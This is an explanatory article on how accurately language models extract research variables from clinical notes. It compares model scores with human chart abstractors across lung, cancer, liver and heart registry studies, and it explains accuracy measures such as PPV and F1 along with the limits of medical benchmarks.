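# Zero-shot accuracy of language models on clinical notes: is it reliable enough for research and care?

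## Turning clinical notes into research data

Zero-shot extraction uses a large language model (a program trained on huge quantities of text to reply to the text it receives) to get research data from clinical notes, the free text that healthcare staff write while caring for a patient. A researcher gives the model a patient's notes and a written instruction, and the model fills in one variable, such as smoking status, tumour grade or date of diagnosis. "Zero-shot" means that the instruction contains no worked examples and that nobody has trained the model on the task. Many research groups have compared the models' answers with those of human chart reviewers, and a good number report accuracy close to the human level. They disagree about what conclusions that accuracy supports. A model can be right about nearly 95% of patients even when a third of those it selects for a study do not belong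 in it.

### What the notes hold, and who needs it

An electronic health record keeps some facts in structured fields, such as date of birth, laboratory results and the diagnosis codes that hospitals send to insurers. A computer can search and count these directly. Much of the rest is prose. According to *Real-World Data* (2024), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, "large amounts of key clinical data" are outside the structured fields, in physicians' notes and in documents such as PDF radiology reports. Chen, Maddali and colleagues, who study scarring and inflammation of the lungs, write in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2026) that most clinically relevant data is outside the structured fields.

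Billing codes are a poor substitute for clinical notes because they are recorded for payment. A code may show that a patient has lung cancer but not the tumour's grade, how active the patient was before treatment or whether the tumour shrank afterwards.

Researchers need these details first to choose a cohort, the group of patients they will study. They select patients by stated criteria, and each criterion has to be turned into something they can look up in the record. The FDA guidance gives the example of immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a disorder in which the body destroys its own platelets. It has a diagnosis code, but the FDA wants researchers to check the code against the medical definition, which includes signs and symptoms, platelet levels and the exclusion of other causes. Platelet counts are recorded in a structured field, while a doctor's reasons for ruling out other causes tend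 to be in the notes.

Registries need the same details continuously. A registry is a standing database that records the same variables for every patient with a given disease, procedure or product. Its usual purposes are to describe the course of a disease, find out which treatments work and at what cost, watch for harm, and measure the quality of care (Gliklich, Leavy and Dreyer, 2020, *Registries for Evaluating Patient Outcomes*). Cancer registries are the best-known example. In the United States, state and federal law requires hospitals to report their cancer cases, and the counts of new cancers come from those reports.

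### The cost of reading charts by hand

Chart abstraction is the traditional way to collect data for a cohort or registry. A trained abstractor reads the patient's record and enters the variables into a database one by one. Cancer registries call abstractors registrars.

In *Cancer Registrar Workload and Staffing Study*, Hailer, Miller and Chapman (2024) surveyed US hospital registries. Registrars estimated that a simple case took about an hour and a quarter and a complex one two and a half hours. Their managers gave lower figures, while more than half of the experts interviewed afterwards thought a complex case could take even longer. Registrars spend much of this time finding information, and one interviewee estimated that a complete entry draws on records from eight or nine facilities. A full-time post covered 441 cases a year on average, and about a quarter of registries had vacancies.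 These findings are all self-reported, and the survey had a low response rate.

Other specialties also pay people to extract data from charts. Mercy, a health system based in St. Louis, employed 15 registered nurses to abstract charts and review data quality for its cardiac registries, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Clinical registries* (2016).

Registry data are also slow to arrive. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) gives registries 22 months after the end of a calendar year to report that year's cancers. Cases from 2023 reached the public in April 2026, and the count for the newest year in each release is still about 4% below its eventual total. Reading charts accounts for only part of the lag, since registries also have to merge duplicate reports and correct old ones. Researchers can't use such data to learn how patients are doing on a drug that came out last year.

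GPT-4 reviewed patient records much faster than a trained clinician in *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, a 2026 paper on an inflammatory disease of the esophagus. The clinician needed 15 to 20 minutes per record, or 250 to 333 hours for 1,000 patients. GPT-4 took 10 to 12 seconds and cost $0.50 to $0.80 per record, after 60 to 80 hours of development. At those rates, the time saved makes up for the development time after about 180 to 320 records, if nobody spends time checking the answers.

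### One extraction, step by step

Performance status is a clinician's rating of how well a patient manages daily activities, and most cancer trials use it to decide who may enter. The most common scale, ECOG, runs from 0 for a fully active patient to 5 for one who has died. Clinicians often record the score only in a progress note.

*Universal Abstraction* (Wong, Preston and colleagues, 2025), a project of Microsoft and the Providence health system, presents a prompt template for variables of this sort. The template opens with general instructions that tell the model what medical abstraction is. The definition of the variable follows, and here it asks for the scale, which must be ECOG, KPS, PPS or Lansky, and the score, with the instruction "Extract only the numerical value." The template then shows the required answer format, a list of labelled fields in JSON, a text format that a database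 can read. The patient's note goes in last.

If a note contains the invented line "Tolerating chemotherapy, working part time, ECOG 1", the model should return one entry with ECOG as the scale, 1 as the value and "ECOG 1" as the supporting text. Ordinary software then converts synonyms to standard terms, merges repeated mentions from nearby dates, and attaches the patient's identifier.

For cancer staging, a much harder task, Wong and colleagues made the model write out its reasoning and copy the supporting passage before it gave a value. Without the passage, GPT-4's accuracy on the detailed site of the tumour fell only from 64.3% to 62.4%. The passage is more useful to whoever has to check the result. The system in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* returns every value with a citation to its source, so a clinician can go straight to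 the passage. Even when a quotation is genuine, another note may still contradict it.

Registry work requires the same procedure on a larger scale. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight variables for 5,939 patients at the University of North Carolina's health system. One variable was laterality, the side of the body where a tumour began, which has seven permitted codes. The prompt gave the definition and codes from the national data dictionary, along with the coding rules that human registrars follow. The model had to return the variable's name and number, a code, and an explanation of its choice.

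People also chose which notes the model would see. The median patient had 202 reports. Two oncologists picked the five most relevant types, and the researchers kept only reports from 60 days before diagnosis to 365 days after it. That left a median of 39 reports per patient, or about 36,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The diagnosis date came from the registry itself, so a hospital working on new patients would first have to find that date.

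The last step was to check that each answer was a permitted code. Fuchs and colleagues repaired small slips, such as a missing full stop in a tumour-site code, and counted every other invalid answer, including blanks, as wrong. The stronger models sometimes returned no value, with an explanation that the record held too little information, while the weaker ones tended to guess more often. This scoring treated a blank the same as a wrong guess and gave full credit for a lucky one.

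### Rules, trained classifiers and worked examples

Computers extracted data from notes long before language models could. The oldest method uses hand-written rules, such as a search for "ECOG" followed by a digit. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) explain in their review, *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, that rules are easy to inspect and work well when every report follows a rigid template. They struggle with negation ("no evidence of metastasis"), uncertainty, the order of events, and the writing habits of hospitals they weren't written for.

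Trained classifiers replaced many of the rules. People label a large set of records with the right answers, and a program learns the pattern from them. The cancer staging classifier that Wong and colleagues used for comparison was trained on the records of 23,438 patients. Each variable needs its own labels, and these go out of date. When the staging manual changes edition, the same tumour can be T2 in December and T3 in January, so a classifier trained on the old labels learns the wrong answer.

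Few-shot prompting is the method closest to zero-shot prompting. The researcher includes one or more worked examples in the prompt, such as a sentence about a patient on a statin followed by the list the model should produce from it. The distinction between the two methods is not sharp. Wong and colleagues call their method zero-shot, but some of their prompts contain fixed snippets that illustrate how to apply a guideline.

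*Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to prompting in this field. It showed that GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could handle several extraction tasks without special training in medicine. With no examples, GPT-3 correctly expanded 86% of ambiguous abbreviations in short snippets of notes ("pt" can mean patient, physical therapy or prothrombin time), compared with 71% for an earlier system trained on millions of hospital notes.

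In the comparison by Wong and colleagues, zero-shot extraction with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat the rules and classifiers it would replace by only about two points on average. Hand-written rules for performance status already scored 98.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure explained below, and the model scored 99.4. A classifier with about 50,000 labels was still better at spotting new cancer diagnoses, by 91.3 to 88.4. The bigger change was in the labour needed to add a variable, which used to take months of labelling or rule-writing and now takes a written definition. A project can therefore extract dozens of variables that nobody has studied closely, which makes it more important to know what the scores mean.

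### What the scores measure

Researchers score a model by comparing its answers with a reference standard, the set of answers they treat as correct. One or more human abstractors usually create this standard, and abstractors do not always agree.

Suppose a model reads the notes of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have some condition, and decides whether each patient has it. The model finds 90% of the patients who have the condition and correctly rules out 95% of those who do not.

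| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| Model answers no | 10 (misses) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts. The last column below gives the scores of a program that answers "no" for everyone without reading any notes.

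| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Model | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 945 / 1,000 | 94.5% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the model finds | 90 / 100 | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it rules out | 855 / 900 | 95% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | Share of "yes" answers that are right | 90 / 135 | 66.7% | undefined |
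| F1 score | Harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity | 180 / 235 | 0.77 | 0 |

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to understand and the easiest to be misled by. The model scores 94.5%, only 4.5 points more than the useless program. F1 avoids this problem because it leaves out true negatives, so a large number of healthy patients cannot raise it, and because it is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either precision or recall is low. Accuracy can also mislead on real data. In the abbreviation task of Agrawal and colleagues, always guessing the most common meaning was right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for the earlier system. On macro F1, which averages the score over all possible meanings so that rare ones count as much as common ones, guessing got 0.28 and the earlier system 0.51.

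PPV can also mislead, because it depends on how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients have the condition, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 49 others. PPV falls to 27%, while accuracy rises slightly to 94.9%. A PPV from a specialist clinic, where the disease is common, is therefore a poor guide to the PPV of a search through a whole hospital's records.

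The right accuracy measure depends on how the data will be used. A researcher who builds a cohort from the 135 "yes" answers gets 45 patients without the condition, and these can distort the study's result in ways that depend on who they are. For a registry that counts new cases, the 10 that the model missed matter at least as much. An accuracy figure for dates means very little unless it states how far off a date can be and still count as correct. Fuchs and colleagues measured accuracy for exact matches, for dates within 7 days, and for dates within 30 days, because a registrar must enter one precise date while a trial team often needs only the rough period.

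People who agree on these definitions still draw different conclusions from the scores. Some hold that models already match human reviewers, who also make mistakes. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a 2026 study in radiation oncology, found that about 7.5% of the routinely entered test data did not match the values that reviewers settled on. Others reply that high scores come mostly from single, well-chosen notes and fall once a model has to work through a patient's entire hospital record. Many would use the model only to draft the data, with a person checking and correcting its answers before anyone relies on them. Some would accept some error, measure it on a sample of records with known answers, and statistically correct the study's results.

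## The case that models already match human chart reviewers

Registries and research databases already depend on what people copy out of charts, and people make mistakes when they copy. Supporters of automatic extraction therefore argue that a model is good enough if it makes no more errors than the abstractor it replaces would have made with the same charts. If it can do that for a few cents per patient, they argue, researchers who insist on a stricter standard lose a great deal of data without improving its quality.

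Scoring a model against a single abstractor can understate the model's accuracy. Borfitz (2025), in *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models*, interviewed Aaron Cohen, an oncologist at Flatiron Health, a company that turns patient records into research data. Cohen points out that researchers who assume the human was always right will never find the cases where the model was right and the human was wrong. Those cases are counted as model errors. If 7.5% of the reference values are wrong, as in the radiation oncology data described earlier, a model that read every chart perfectly would score only 92.5%.

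Whether a model matches human reviewers also depends on who they are, since a specialist who knows the disease is harder to match than a research coordinator with many charts to review.

### Single documents and yes-or-no questions

Chen and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, made one of the most direct comparisons. They asked 12 models and three lung specialists the same ten yes-or-no questions about 100 patients, such as whether the patient had sarcoidosis or whether breathing symptoms had got worse. The specialists answered separately, then met to agree on final answers, which became the reference standard. Their original answers matched that standard 96.2% of the time on average. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, scored 97.5%. Six other models were statistically indistinguishable from the specialists, and five were worse.

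The specialists made mistakes when they overlooked facts in wordy notes or departed from the written instructions, under which, for example, an emergency-room visit did not count as a hospitalization. The scoring favoured them, since each had helped write the answer key.

In other ways the task was easy. The models saw only the latest note from a specialist clinic, with a median length of about 1,800 words. Every patient had visited the clinic at least three times, so the doctors had had time to reach a diagnosis. Before the test, a lung physician rewrote the prompts over three to five rounds, until GPT-4o answered every question correctly on ten other notes from the same clinic. Short, simple questions had worked poorly. The final prompts were lists of rules, including one for which section of the note to trust when two conflicted. Another hospital might have to redo this work for its own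 notes.

Yes-or-no questions are also easier, because guessing gets about half of them right. Chen and colleagues asked two of the models to name the type of lung disease from seven categories. Accuracy was 91.1% for gpt-oss-120b, down from 97.5% on the yes-or-no questions, and 88.0% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, down from 97.0%. Nobody had refined the prompt for this harder task, which may explain part of the drop. The finding of human-level accuracy covers only the yes-or-no questions, and even there, high accuracy can obscure missed cases. GPT-4o, one of the models that matched the specialists, was 95.5% accurate but found only 90.3% of the true "yes" answers.

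Accuracy was lowest on the question about worsening symptoms, generally between 80% and 90%. Many notes recorded more coughing in the history section and then called the patient stable in the plan, often because the doctor had carried text forward from an earlier visit. A better model can't fully resolve these contradictions. The specialists also disagreed more on this question.

Pathology reports are a similar test, since each one describes a single specimen. In *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026) ran an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 2,073 Hungarian reports and compared its answers with a database that clinical experts had filled in by hand. The model matched the database on 99.5% of entries for sex, 95.6% for T stage (the size and extent of the tumour), 87.5% for tumour type and 78.1% for exact tumour size.

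Some of the mismatches were not really errors, because Posta and colleagues counted the model as wrong when it gave a more specific answer than the database, such as "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma" instead of "adenocarcinoma". They describe the agreement as near-human, but they compared the model with only one set of human answers. To judge whether 78.1% is a good score for tumour size, we would need to know how often two human reviewers agree.

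*General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy*, a 2026 study of liver disease, reports the highest score, but on simulated notes. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 50 discharge summaries with 45 variables in each. The model agreed with the consensus of manual reviewers on 99.24% of the 2,250 values and disagreed on about 17. It invented information twice. It also made two errors serious enough to affect a patient's care, both about the cause of a disease that had several contributing factors.

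Simulated notes put nobody's privacy at risk, and researchers can deliberately include rare and difficult combinations. A score of 99% on them shows that the model can read dense medical prose, distinguish 45 definitions and return its answers in the right format. A model that failed this test would be unlikely to succeed on real charts.

But whoever writes a simulated summary decides what is in it. Real charts lack letters that never arrived from another hospital, and they contain old text that nobody deleted and conflicting opinions from doctors. The summaries in the liver study imitated the variety of real records, but they can't show how often these problems occur in a particular hospital or how often they mislead the model. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, is the newest model in this section's comparisons. Stronger models have appeared since and may reason better about the cause of a disease,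 but they still can't use information that is missing from the record.

Newer models do not always score higher. In the lung study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.0%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 95.5%. Chen and colleagues suspect that later training made the newer model worse at following an instruction to answer only yes or no. They also refined the prompts on GPT-4o, which may have disadvantaged other companies' models.

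### Whole charts and harder variables

The best evidence for this view comes from much harder material. *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records* (Dickerson, McClure and colleagues, 2026) studied the charts of 100 Stanford breast cancer patients. The sample came from patients who had had a commercial genetic test of their cancer, which favours complicated cases. The median chart held about 3,100 pages of text, and the median patient had received seven lines of therapy (a line is a drug or combination of drugs taken until the doctors change the plan).

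The software split each document into paragraph-sized pieces and searched them separately for each variable, using exact words, keyword ranking or similarity of meaning. For the date of diagnosis, it searched pathology reports first and then clinic notes. It sent the pieces it found to a model with each variable's prompt. Dickerson and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave them all the same text.

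The best model agreed with an expert oncologist for 99% of patients on whether the cancer had come back, for 96% on HER2 status (a marker that guides drug choice), and for 91% on cancer stage. Dates counted as correct if they fell within 90 days of the oncologist's.

Treatment history was harder. For this, Dickerson and colleagues also had answers from a second oncologist and from research coordinators who had read the charts in 2022. The table shows how closely each matched the first oncologist, measured by Jaccard similarity averaged over patients. This is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either, so identical lists score 1.

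| Reader | Cancer drugs | Exact lines of therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Second oncologist | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Best model | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Second-best model | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Research coordinators | 0.70 | 0.53 |

All four models beat the coordinators. The coordinators also did worse as the charts got longer, while most of the models performed about the same. This is a strong argument for using the models where coordinators would otherwise do the work. The argument is weaker where an oncologist would do it, because an oncologist was still clearly better at reconstructing lines of therapy.

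The two best models agreed with each other more closely on drugs (0.96) than either did with the oncologist. Both read the same extracts, so neither saw any passage that the search had missed. A second model reading the same extracts would not catch errors caused by those missing passages.

Dickerson and colleagues then ran the same survival analysis on the oncologists' data and on the models' data. Median survival was 78.2 months in every version. The main analysis made a match more likely, because fewer than half of the patients had a recorded date of death and it treated everyone else as having died at their last follow-up. That date comes from the last note in the chart and should be much the same whoever reads it. But the survival curves were also similar under the standard method, which makes no such assumption.

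One result changed noticeably when the data came from the models instead of the oncologists. In the oncologists' data, patients whose cancer lacked hormone receptors had a higher risk of death, with a hazard ratio of 1.86 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.93). The models' data gave hazard ratios of 1.66 and 1.60, with intervals that extended below 1, so by the usual convention only the oncologists' data show an effect. The estimates did not differ significantly from one another, and a sample of 100 patients is too small to tell whether the gap is real.

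Stanford's Center for Digital Health funded the work. Two of the researchers declared ties to drug companies, and none declared a tie to a model developer.

Flatiron has a more direct commercial interest, since it supplies research datasets to clients and is an affiliate of the drug company Roche. Its researchers studied whether and when a patient's cancer got worse, which is one of the most valuable and messiest variables in cancer research. Researchers need it to calculate progression-free survival, the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. Flatiron Health (2025) announced that a model from Anthropic had extracted progression events in 14 types of cancer with F1 scores similar to expert abstractors', and that estimates of progression-free survival were nearly identical.

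The study accounts for human error by having two expert abstractors review the same charts. It uses one abstractor's answers as the reference and scores both the other abstractor and the model against them. If the second abstractor had an F1 score of 0.80, for example, a model with 0.79 would have done about as well as a trained person.

However, the announcement gives no F1 scores, and the wording varies. *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025) says that the models "approached expert human performance", a more modest claim than "similar". Cohen told Borfitz that the results were weaker for endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer, where the model had trouble telling the tests that lead to a first diagnosis of advanced cancer from the early signs of progression.

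Flatiron also had advantages that few other groups could match. Its prompts drew on rules it had written for its human abstractors over ten years, including rules for odd cases. Its staff knew which documents were most likely to hold the answer and steered the model towards them. Cohen warns that a model given too many documents starts to give wrong answers.

The human abstractors and the model all worked from Flatiron's rules, so the comparison shows how consistently each applied them, but not whether the rules catch every progression. Flatiron had required a clinician to confirm that the cancer had progressed, which was too narrow for prostate cancer, where the sign is often a change in PSA, a protein in the blood. *Customization of a Large Language Model Approach* (Magee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to include such changes. Between 20% and 36% of patients, depending on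 the stage of disease and line of therapy, had at least one progression event that appeared only in their PSA results.

Flatiron has since published results for other prostate cancer variables in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer ... Dataset* (Ward, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which compared a model with abstractors on test sets of 349 to 500 patients. The model's F1 score was about 2% lower than the abstractors' for both the date of first diagnosis and the date when the cancer had spread, and 0.5% lower for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. Median survival in one group of patients was 25.3 months in the model's data and 24.4 in the abstractors' data. In another group, it was 15.8 and 15.9 months.

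These small differences are better evidence than the announcement about 14 cancers. Matching medians are still a limited test, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Flatiron Health therefore included other checks in VALID, the validation framework it published in a journal in 2026.

The universal abstraction project is weaker evidence that models match people, because Wong and colleagues compared GPT-4o only with older software, not with a second human abstractor. GPT-4o found all 27 progression events in a set of lung cancer imaging reports, but 31% of the events it reported were wrong. On cancer staging, judged against the hospital's cancer registry, its accuracy ranged from 51.4% for the extent of the tumour before treatment to 94.1% for whether tissue samples showed distant spread.

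Some of those mismatches probably reflect missing records, since registrars can consult documents from other hospitals and the model could not. But Wong and colleagues also made the staging task easier by leaving out patients with more than one primary cancer and those without a pathology report within 30 days of diagnosis. Much of the team works for Microsoft, which sells access to GPT models through its cloud service. Even so, they write that most clinical applications will need a person to verify the results.

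### Time and money

The models' advantage in speed and cost is much harder to dispute. In the lung study, a model took one or two seconds to answer a question about a note. Answering all ten questions cost from about half a cent to a dollar per note, depending on the model. The Hungarian system processed its 2,073 reports in 49 minutes on local servers, so no patient data had to leave the institution. In the liver study, extraction with Gemini 3 Pro was 13.4 times faster than manual review and cost 95.1% less.

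Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), mostly breast surgeons at the Catholic University of Korea, also measured physicians' time in *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*. They studied patients who had surgery at five hospitals in 2019. One surgeon at each hospital read charts and filled in a form, for a total of 1,366 cases, which took seven months and about 1,025 hours. For a separate set of 1,734 cases, two physicians pasted text from a data warehouse into Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This took 12 days and about 96 hours, 91% fewer hours than the manual review. Kang and colleagues reported that the model cost $0.15 per case.

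The workloads differed, however, because the surgeons' form had 89 variables and Claude extracted 31. If the hours cover only the cases in the comparison, the surgeons spent about 30 seconds on each value and the physicians who used Claude spent about six, which is still nearly 80% less time. Part of the job had also been done beforehand, since the warehouse had removed names and sorted the text into sheets for diagnosis, surgery and pathology.

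The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues checked 50 cases from each group on 18 variables, or 900 values per group. They found no errors in the surgeons' data and 83 in Claude's. Claude's accuracy was therefore 90.8%, just above the 90% they had set as the passing mark. With 900 values, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 89% to 93%, and the range would be wider if errors cluster in certain patients.

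The two groups contained different patients. The checkers compared the surgeons' entries with the full health record but compared Claude's answers only with the text from the warehouse, so a fact that never reached the warehouse could not count against Claude. The study therefore can't show whether Claude and a surgeon would have given the same answers for the same patient.

Claude had particular trouble with patients who had more than one operation. In 122 of 260 such cases (47%), it failed to combine the information from successive operations, usually because it took data from only one. A surgeon who reads the whole chart can see that the lymph nodes were removed in a second operation. This failure is a serious weakness in a breast cancer database, even if Claude's average score is acceptable.

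### Data that nobody would have collected

Low cost also makes it possible to build datasets that people would never have had time to build. Cohen (2025) argues in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* that manual abstraction does not scale to the more than five million records in Flatiron's network. The model-derived prostate cancer dataset that Ward and colleagues examined covers 373,524 patients. Reading that many charts at the Korean surgeons' pace of 45 minutes per case would take about 280,000 hours, or a year's work for 140 people.

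Dataset size matters most to researchers who study rare cancers or unusual treatments, because even a large dataset may contain only a few hundred relevant patients. Without a model, these researchers would in practice often have no data, so a fairly high error rate may be acceptable if they know what it is. Cohen also warns that small errors can add up. A date that is wrong by a few days can put events in the wrong order, so a patient seems to start a treatment before the diagnosis.

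Models can also fill gaps in data that people have already collected. The experts who built the Hungarian database left the T stage blank for 1,136 patients and the tumour size blank for 316. The model proposed a stage for 713 of the 1,136 and a size for 289 of the 316. Posta and colleagues measured accuracy only where there was a human answer to compare, so the model's accuracy scores don't cover these values. Some of the blank stages may be correct because the report never gave one.

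Flatiron Health's *Japanese language EHR LLM extraction of longitudinal unstructured ECOG performance status* describes a similar benefit. A model found the patient's performance status in about half of the records where human reviewers had missed information, for less than 5% of the cost of manual abstraction.

In the Korean study, Claude recorded 41 deaths among its 1,734 cases (2.4%), while the surgeons recorded 11 among their 1,366 (0.8%). Longer follow-up can't explain the difference, because follow-up for Claude's cases ended about three months earlier. Kang and colleagues suggest that the surgeons fell into a routine and overlooked deaths noted in scattered parts of the record, while Claude reviewed every record equally thoroughly.

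If that is right, it is a strong argument against treating manual review as the gold standard. But the patients and sources were different. Even at Claude's higher rate, a validation sample of 50 cases would be expected to contain only about one death, so it provides almost no evidence about who was right. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra deaths could be extraction errors. Someone would have to check the 41 records to find out.

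## The case that high scores do not carry over to whole patient records

Critics of these results mostly accept the scores but object that the tests leave out the slowest part of an abstractor's job, which is finding the information. Cancer registrars spend much of their time on this search. In most published tests, someone has already done it, and the model only has to read one pathology report or the latest note from one clinic. A hospital filling a registry starts with everything written about the patient, including notes that are out of date, copied or wrong.

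The critics' best evidence is two registry studies from the summer of 2026, one on heart procedures and one on cancer. Both are easier to understand when compared with the benchmarks that produced most of the earlier scores.

### What medical benchmarks contain

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that lets researchers compare models. The most famous medical benchmarks are exams. MedQA draws on the US medical licensing exam and MedMCQA on Indian entrance exams, and both offer four answer choices. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on these and two similar benchmarks in September 2026. The best score on MedQA was 94.7%, and the pass mark is 60%. When the models had to write their own answers without answer choices, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

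Some registry variables resemble the easier version of that test. A model coding laterality can rule out the codes that don't fit, but it has no list of options for the date of diagnosis. Exams also test general medical knowledge, whereas an abstractor mostly needs to find out what happened to one patient.

Other benchmarks use real notes with identifying details removed. Few hospitals release such notes, so researchers reuse the same collections, especially MIMIC, which comes from a Boston hospital. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), which describes work with clinical researchers on abstraction tools, reports that notes taken directly from a hospital's system are often messier and less consistent than the standard collections. Synthetic notes, such as those in the liver study, are even less like the notes in hospital systems.

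MedHELM is one of two large benchmark suites that try to cover more of medical work. Twenty-nine clinicians reviewed its list of medical tasks, which grew to 121, and researchers assembled 37 benchmarks to represent them. They keep 14 of the datasets private, partly to keep the text out of models' training data. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) compared nine models from 2024 and early 2025. The models scored highest on the benchmark for pulling specified facts out of a clinical note, which is the one most like a single-note extraction study. They did poorly at assigning billing codes to MIMIC notes.

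The other suite, BRIDGE, is the source of the most quoted contrast in this debate. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, collected 87 tasks from 59 sources of real clinical text in nine languages. They report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, scored 92 on licensing-exam questions and only 44.2 out of 100 on BRIDGE. (A statement on the work, Mass General Brigham's *Evaluating AI Performance for Everyday Patient Care*, sets the 92 beside a score of 44.8, which belongs to a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

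The score of 44.2 is an average across different types of task, so it does not mean "wrong more than half the time". Without worked examples, the best model for each type scored 87.6 at judging whether one statement follows from another, 70.9 at sorting texts into categories, 49.4 at finding and labelling medical terms, and 9.9 at assigning standard codes. The average also includes summaries and free-text answers, which need a different kind of scoring.

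Part of the low score has little to do with how well models understand the notes. When Wu and colleagues added five randomly chosen worked examples to each prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the same notes rose from 43.8 to 55.5. The examples presumably showed the model what the annotators counted as an answer, such as where a medical term begins and ends. BRIDGE is therefore weak evidence that models can't understand clinical notes, but much better evidence that a high score on one task is a poor guide to performance on another.

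The public leaderboard for *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, listed 107 models after its April 2026 update. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B had the highest zero-shot average, 46.74. On one set of Spanish radiology reports, it scored 95.12 for naming the area of the body but 1.22 for the most detailed of three levels of diagnosis code. The testing company Vals AI found a similar gap in 2026, when leading models scored 85–88% on doctors' paperwork and mostly 49–53% on medical coding.

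### How a test can flatter a model

Giving a model the right document probably raises its score the most. In *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*, McPhaul, Kreimeyer and colleagues (2026) gave a commercial extraction system the surgical pathology reports of 330 patients with pancreatic cancer. The system ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and averaged 96.7% accuracy over seven variables. It averaged 93.7% on 34 breast cancer reports, even though nobody had adjusted the instructions for them.

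*Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) compared models with people. Researchers at Brown University tried 22 models on 2,416 reports, from three hospitals, of procedures on the brain's blood vessels. Where the answers differed, experts decided who was right. The best model beat staff without clinical training on seven of eight variables and did about as well as junior medical students. Results like these leave little doubt that models can match many human readers on a single report, but they don't measure how often a model would have picked the right report out of two hundred.

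A more familiar worry is contamination, where a model may have memorized the answers because the test questions were in its training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by asking models to reconstruct each question from its answer choices alone. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four, which suggests that some of the exams were in their training data. But their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorization was not the main reason for their scores.

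Signs of contamination are fainter for clinical notes. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency-department diagnoses, researchers cut MIMIC radiology reports off halfway through the findings and asked models to continue them. Because radiologists reuse many stock phrases, the researchers also compared each continuation with an unrelated report as a control. Two commercial models reproduced slightly more of the real reports than of the unrelated ones, but the longest match was only twelve tokens, which a stock phrase could explain. Wu and colleagues also found that most BRIDGE tasks did not appear to be in the models' training data. These probes can't detect exposure that changed a model's behaviour without leaving it able to recite the text. Still, present evidence suggests that contamination explains much less of the high scores than the choice of documents does.

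Some test sets also raise PPV by including about as many patients with a condition as without it, which is convenient for labelers. On such a set, 95% of the "yes" answers from the model in the earlier worked example would be correct, rather than only two-thirds.

PPV was much lower in a Canadian test on unselected notes. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) had open models repeat a chart review of 10,659 adults admitted to a Calgary hospital, looking for other illnesses the patients had. Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, had a mean sensitivity of 0.96 and a mean PPV of 0.7. It missed very little, but about three in ten of the conditions it reported were not in the reference data. A smaller model, Phi-4, had a lower sensitivity (0.81) but a higher PPV (0.77). Martin and colleagues conclude that such models are already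 good enough to replace some administrative data. Billing codes can be poor, so this is a low standard, but meeting it is still useful.

### A heart registry, question by question

An average can also hide the questions that a model gets wrong. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, tested this on CathPCI, a US registry of heart catheterizations and procedures that open blocked coronary arteries. More than 1,600 hospitals contribute to it. The study covered 232 registry questions and 25 patients. Not every question applied to every patient, so there were 4,214 answers, or about 169 per patient.

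Two certified abstractors answered every question independently. They agreed on about 98% and settled the rest by discussion, and the resulting answers became the reference standard. Before seeing any model output, they also sorted the questions into six categories by how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning each involved.

The more complex questions went to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, and the simpler ones to the much older Claude Haiku 3.5. Each prompt contained the registry's definition of the question, the permitted answers if there were any, and an instruction to answer when confident and decline otherwise.

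The models matched the abstractors exactly on 87% of answers. Another 2% contained the right value along with something else, 9% were wrong, and the models declined to answer 1%. The 9% comes to about 15 wrong entries per patient. The abstractors had an advantage because they wrote the answer key, but they agreed with each other 98% of the time before any discussion, so that advantage can't account for a gap this large.

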